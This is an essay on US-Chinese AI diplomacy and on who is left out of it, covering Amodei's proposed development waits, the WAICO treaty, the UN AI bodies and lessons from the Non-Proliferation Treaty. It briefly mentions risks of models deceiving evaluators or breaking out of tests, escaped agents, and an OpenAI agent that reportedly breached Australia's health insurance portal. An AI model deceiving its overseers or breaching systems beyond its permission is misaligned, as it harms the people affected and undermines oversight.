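Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.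 He opposes a general pause.

Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories while models are in training. China does not require this, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A Chinese standards committee has listed some of the same dangers, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of tests, but its framework is only guidance. Binding rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. The two governments could still compare what each can do under its own laws, which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA was a realistic subject for the dialogue.

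Neither government has agreed to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's insistence that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so". David Sacks, one of his advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Beijing's accounts of the September and November summits mention safety and human control but not slower development. An equal pause would keep China behind, so China has less reason than the United States to accept one.

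The United States might be able to take one of Amodei's waits alone without losing its lead. The best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best public American models by about three months in early December, and a leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests, an assumption in Gan's model. But Amodei wants a wait before each big step, and several in a row could erase the American lead unless Chinese developers waited too.

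## Who is left out, and what does that cost?

The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing leaves out the other 191 members of the United Nations. Most play little part in other AI diplomacy either. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN system. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Natorski likewise finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important efforts.

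Exclusion could do harm in four ways. People elsewhere bear risks they had no say in. Rules written by two countries may suit only those two. Excluded governments may ignore the rules or host activities that the rules forbid. A closed group may also divide markets or protect its own lead. There is good evidence that outsiders bear the risks, but so far very little that the two powers are dividing the market.

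### Risks without a say

A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning largely determine whether its model can produce sexual images of children. If it can, people can make such images wherever the model is available. Schwab and colleagues use this example to show how much other governments depend on foreign companies' decisions. A government can punish the person who made the image, but it usually can't tell a foreign developer how to train the model.

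A study covered the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty AI middle powers, meaning jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or regional rule-makers. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of four subjects: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were binding law, and outside the European Union no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered the uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its abilities, so the authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

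The governments caused some of this weakness themselves, and Schwab and colleagues argue that these governments could fix much of it at home without waiting for an international agreement. People outside the United States and China would face the same risks even if Washington and Beijing never spoke, and talks that made AI agents safer would protect everyone.

Outsiders lose the chance to ask for things that the two powers don't need. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached its health insurance portal in June, so it would have good reason to want the planned warning channel to cover third countries. Neither government's text on the channel mentions third countries. Allied governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June might also have asked for notice before Washington cut them off again.

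### Whose risks make the agenda

The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI lists different dangers from those that Bessent and He Lifeng are discussing in the American-Chinese talks, where escaped agents and hackers are more prominent. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy's four categories. Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies. System-level risks include bias and poor data protection. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. The last category covers harm to African values, such as the loss of native knowledge.

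"Global Majority" is their term for economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They argue that these countries lack the means to shape the rules. In 2024 only 27% of people in low-income countries used the internet, and researchers expected the cost of training a leading model to reach a billion dollars by 2027. Models trained mostly on data from elsewhere then become the standard these countries have to use.

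A narrow agenda does no harm by itself, since a deal on escaped agents would not stop the African Union from dealing with electronic waste. Problems would arise if other countries adopted the two powers' definitions. If Washington and Beijing defined a serious incident by its cost in dollars, a few hours' disruption at a New York bank might qualify, while a failure that cut millions of Kenyans off from their mobile money might not. Tests could miss problems in the same way. In the government institutes' joint exercise, safeguards were often weaker in languages other than English, and two governments that tested only in English and Mandarin would miss most of these weaknesses.

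Outsiders can write their own rules, but it is unclear whether these would change the models. European privacy law spread because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and saw no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI rules won't spread this way, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra paperwork. They also cite the opposite view, that Europe's code of practice requires changes to the model itself, which would be expensive to make for just one market.

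Larger groups can exclude people too. No African country helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Much of Okolo and Raji's criticism concerns Western bodies like the Council and would apply even if the United States and China had never held talks.

### States that refuse, or host what others forbid

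Chinese developers rented computing power in South-East Asia when they couldn't buy the best American chips. If the two powers limited training at home, a developer might likewise try to move a forbidden training run to another country. The host government might see little reason to stop it, because it had no part in the agreement and wants the investment.

For now, few countries could host such a run, because the two powers control most of the relevant computing capacity and a data centre anywhere else would probably need American chips. But training is getting cheaper. If its cost keeps falling at anything like the faster rates in Barnett's plan, many more governments will eventually have to help enforce a limit agreed between two countries.

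Rules on using models that people have already downloaded would need to involve, from the start, the governments left out of these talks. An excluded state could weaken such a rule without defying it, by assigning no police or technical staff to enforce it.

### When two suppliers agree

In September 1986 the United States and Japan, then the leading makers of computer chips, settled a trade dispute. Japan agreed to monitor the prices of its chip exports to the United States and other countries so that its companies would not sell below cost. A side letter set out the expectation that foreign companies would gain over 20% of Japan's chip market. European buyers feared they would pay more because of an agreement on which they had not been consulted. The European Community complained under world trade rules, and in 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's controls on exports to third countries broke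 those rules.

Memory chip prices rose sharply in the following years, partly because demand recovered. South Korean companies, which had no part in the agreement, used the higher prices to expand. So the agreement cost outsiders money and helped create a new competitor for the two countries that made it.

In a comparable AI agreement, Washington and Beijing might decide that nobody should publish the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. That could prevent attacks, but it would also remove the main alternative to renting a closed American model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep open-weight models as insurance against losing access, alongside negotiated guarantees and shared regional computing. A fair agreement would have to offer these states something in return, such as guaranteed access to closed models for defending their hospitals and power grids.

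There is no public sign that the two governments are discussing this, and they have strong reasons not to cooperate so closely. Chinese developers win foreign customers by giving away models that compete with American ones, and the US government wants those customers to buy from American companies.

### Companies that agree to slow down

Competition law would limit what AI developers can agree among themselves. If the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind privately agreed to delay their next models, American or European authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever the reason for it. In the 1970s, a professional society of American engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is unsafe.

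Companies can also use agreements on safety technology to hide that they intend to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers that adopted a common testing standard could likewise agree never to exceed it.

Telling one another about a flaw is much easier to defend than a coordinated delay, since each company still makes its own decisions. A coordinated delay would need a law or the government's approval. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Amodei's proposed law would avoid the antitrust problem by having the government require the delay.

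A law could still protect the companies that asked for it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps new competitors out, the idea behind Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. An equal wait for every laboratory would keep the leader in front. Outside tests also cost a small developer a larger share of its income than they cost Google. But a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most newcomers, and the wait would delay the leading companies' products too.

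Whether the charge is fair would depend on the details. Lawmakers could require the testers to accept new developers on the same terms as existing ones, and have someone outside the industry set the threshold. If the existing laboratories controlled the terms or the threshold, Sacks would have a strong case.

### Was Shenzhen a "Yalta 2.0"?

After Trump met Xi on November 19, Vladimir Putin joined them for 90 minutes, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met in this format. A Russian journalist asked Putin whether it looked like a "Yalta 2.0", and he nodded, according to Mediafax's *Răspunsul lui Putin când a fost întrebat*. Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the future of Europe at Yalta in February 1945, and the name has since stood for great powers deciding the fate of other countries without them. Putin later said that nobody had divided the world at Yalta and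 that the leaders had only recorded the realities left by the war.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had dismissed the comparison as a game for political scientists. Cotidianul's *Ce a urmărit Kremlinul la întrevederea trilaterală din Shenzhen* quotes Mikhail Troitskiy of Tufts University, who thought Moscow wanted this impression because it would present Russia as one of three powers sharing out spheres of influence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, objected to any negotiations about the war without his country. In early December China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called the meeting "Shenzhen 1.0" and denied that it was a return to joint rule by the major powers, TASS reported.

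The meeting produced no agreement on AI. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration, whose four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. Mynet's *Dünyanın gözü Çin'deki Trump-Putin-Şi zirvesindeydi!* reports that Trump told NBC on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about limits on AI, but it doesn't specify the meeting. The Chinese account of Trump and Xi's own meeting mentions AI, so they probably discussed it there. Someone may have raised it again in private with Putin present.

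Critics have a better case on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, which the three leaders also discussed. Ja Ian Chong of the National University of Singapore said in CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* that this gave the impression of "three powers deciding for others". But the declaration has no timetable and creates no body to carry it out. Fulco points out in *Trump, Xi, And Putin Make History, But No Breakthroughs* that fighting in Ukraine and the Gulf showed how little the three could settle without others. Trump said he would make no final decision about the war in Ukraine without Zelensky.

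The texts Washington and Beijing have published don't set out which countries each could supply with chips or models. The Yalta comparison would fit AI better if the two had agreed on this. Still, other leaders at the summit had reason to dislike its tone. NDTV's *Historic Trump-Xi-Putin Summit Ends With Symbolism, No Substance* reports that Xi said the three powers had a "special responsibility" in the world. Canada's Mark Carney responded that middle powers should build strength at home and find varied partners abroad, and South Korea's Lee Jae Myung called for collective action to secure minerals and energy.

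### Trump, Xi and the developing countries

Trump has spoken openly of a world led by two countries. Before meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, he announced that "the G2" would soon convene, according to TRT World's *Trump describes meeting with Xi as 'G2'*. American thinkers had proposed a "Group of Two" in the late 2000s, and Beijing was wary of it then too. Slovenske novice's *Trojica velesil na Kitajskem* reports that in Shenzhen Trump called AI almost entirely good and argued sharply against regulating it too much. He showed his general dislike of global bodies when he listed the International Criminal Court among "rogue, globalist organizations".

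Xi, by contrast, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that a new organisation would answer the call of the Global South (developing countries). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China is one of the few leading AI powers, and Xi negotiates with Trump while telling other countries that they should all take part. Beijing can point out that it has long wanted the UN to be the main forum, as its diplomats said in Geneva. But it also gains from the contrast with Trump, and it has so far offered little help. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).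 If about 130 countries shared them equally, each would get fewer than eight places a year.

### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, at most two from the same country, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state, first took place in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

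Neither body can give orders to a developer. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, argues that these efforts cannot lead to binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The panel could still give excluded states an account of the risks that doesn't come from Washington, Beijing or a company selling models.

China's new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) had earlier listed 37, with 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa,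 Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, Iran and Serbia. India did not join, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

The agreement aims to widen access to AI, help countries train people, match those that need AI products with those that supply them, and coordinate rules and technical standards. It also promises to address AI's risks, but only civilian ones. Any state can apply, and the treaty sets no political conditions.

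Under the organisation's voting rules, China can't dictate decisions. Each member has a seat on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, which means at least 26 of the 38, and 18 of those 26 could outvote China. China may get more influence from money than from votes, since it is the host and richest member, and the organisation can accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves.

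China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Russia's government adopted it by a decree that took effect on November 26, the Russian business site Klerk.ru reports. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, but it is unclear whether it has them.

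| Forum | Who takes part | What it does on AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-Chinese AI dialogue | Two governments | Exchanges views and plans a warning channel | No third country has a seat |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses the evidence each year | Cannot make rules |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discusses civilian AI each year | Cannot make rules, and Washington opposes a UN role |
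| WAICO | 38 founding members, open to others | Plans training, shared standards and trade in AI products | The United States, the EU's members and India are outside |

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for this organisation with 14 other AI bodies and agreements before the treaty was signed. They scored how much each one emphasised several principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them:

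orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. Six of the eight Western-led cases scored zero on a separate measure of whether they aimed to close the gap with poorer countries. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation both focused on development and offered open membership without a test of political values.

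Their index is slightly skewed, because a body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO on its promises. But the low scores for Western bodies help explain why countries with little interest in Chinese politics might join. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, asks whether WAICO will give members a real choice or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. A contributor to CEIAS, a Central European think tank, called China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" but warned Europe not to dismiss it.

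A country can join WAICO without taking China's side. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped to start. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO before November, when the United States began requiring licences for their chip imports. All three have reasons to stay on good terms with both powers.

### What small groups do better

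The record on AI is mixed on whether small groups are faster, as their supporters say. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, but three years later there had been only two known sessions. In less time, the UN adopted its first resolution on AI, agreed to create the panel and the dialogue, and set up both. WAICO went from a proposal to a treaty signed by 29 countries in a year. A small group is fast when its members want something, and for much of that time the United States and China wanted little from each other on AI.

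Large groups can also move quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and Moscow said nothing publicly for nearly three days. By late September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to warn other countries of nuclear accidents that might affect them. Researchers at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, expect that meaningful global coordination on AI will also come only after a crisis that crosses borders.

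Secrecy is a better argument for keeping a group small, because a government can't safely send 193 countries the details of a software flaw before anyone has repaired it. But this only justifies keeping the logs and methods private. The group could still publish its definition of a serious incident and the number of warnings sent each year without revealing those details.

The best argument for small groups is that only a few governments can restrain frontier developers. A resolution by 191 countries would not oblige Anthropic or Moonshot to delay a model. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, thinks middle powers waste effort trying to restrain these developers. In his view, they should focus on how people use AI in their own countries, because Washington won't accept foreign control over American developers.

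Leicht's advice fits Kenya better than the Netherlands. The Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese supply machines, memory or chips that American developers need, so they could ask for a say in an agreement in return for helping to enforce it. Most African and Latin American governments lack that bargaining power, which is a reason for others to offer them a place in the talks.

### A bargain that others joined

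The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began largely as an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals that both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, though they had not yet agreed on inspections. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

Other countries improved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before they signed it. Mexico and others won firmer promises that members could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. The superpowers had wanted the treaty to last forever but accepted an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

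President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American alliances and pressure also kept countries from building bombs. But nearly every state has joined the treaty, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991.

The treaty also divided the world permanently, recognising as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before January 1, 1967. India refused to join and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries then began meeting privately in London to restrict nuclear exports, and developing countries resented the group as a cartel. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, the treaty's best-known objector, giving it access to civil nuclear trade without requiring it to give up its weapons.

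States without nuclear weapons complain most about disarmament. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by well over half since the 1980s, but the last treaty limiting those arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

Washington and Beijing could follow the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by drafting an AI agreement and letting other countries change it before it becomes final. They would have to offer something of value, as the nuclear powers did with civil technology, and access to models and computing is the obvious equivalent. But most excluded countries would have less leverage, because few could train a frontier model today, whereas Sweden and others could have built a bomb in the 1960s. The two powers may therefore feel little need to offer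 anything until training becomes cheap enough for more countries to do it.

### Ways to let others in

In a 2012 article on climate talks, the political scientist Robyn Eckersley accepted that small groups can help but argued that a club of the largest polluters would be unjust and would probably serve its own members. Her alternative, "inclusive minilateralism", is a small council that represents the most capable countries, those most responsible for the problem, and those most vulnerable to it.

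Choosing members by capability, responsibility and vulnerability is harder for AI than for climate change. The United States and China are both the most capable and the most responsible, so the argument would be over who represents the vulnerable. They are harder to identify because an escaped AI agent could attack a hospital almost anywhere, whereas rising seas threaten particular islands. Regional bodies could choose their own representatives, as the African Union has done in the G20 since becoming a permanent member in 2023. These representatives would be most useful in talks on definitions and testing standards. They should not have to approve each urgent warning, because that would delay the warnings.

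If the group published its entry criteria, other countries would know how to join. A criterion based on capability, such as having a developer that trains models above California's threshold, would be easy to apply but would reward countries for building what the group wants to control. The non-proliferation treaty avoided that incentive by setting a fixed date after which no country could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. A better criterion would admit any country that agreed to test models, report incidents and enforce the group's rules at home.

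The powerful members would want to keep more control in a larger group. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes how the United States gave up some control to have an international satellite communications system, Intelsat, though it could have built one alone. By contrast, the International Seabed Authority, which lacks weighted voting, failed to win American membership. ITER, a fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, gives the EU about 45% of the votes and other members about 10% each, and requires unanimity on many issues. Washington and Beijing might accept a wider AI group on similar terms, though countries with few votes could reasonably say they were still excluded.

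The two governments could report to the UN without adding members to their talks, by sending a joint summary to the Global Dialogue each year. Beijing would find it hard to object after calling for a central UN role. Washington would be harder to persuade, since it voted against the scientific panel and has said that its talks with China must not drift toward global governance.

The two governments could more easily publish the same summary themselves. It could include a definition of a serious incident, the number of warnings each side had sent and, once the flaws were fixed, what engineers had learned. Other governments could then use or criticise the definition. They would still have no vote, and a summary containing only good news would be of little use to them.

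The excluded countries might gain most from a promise to warn them. The convention adopted after Chernobyl already gives countries without a nuclear reactor the right to be told about an accident that may affect them. Washington and Beijing could promise the same for AI incidents without admitting other countries to their talks. With such a warning, Australia could have changed its passwords in June.
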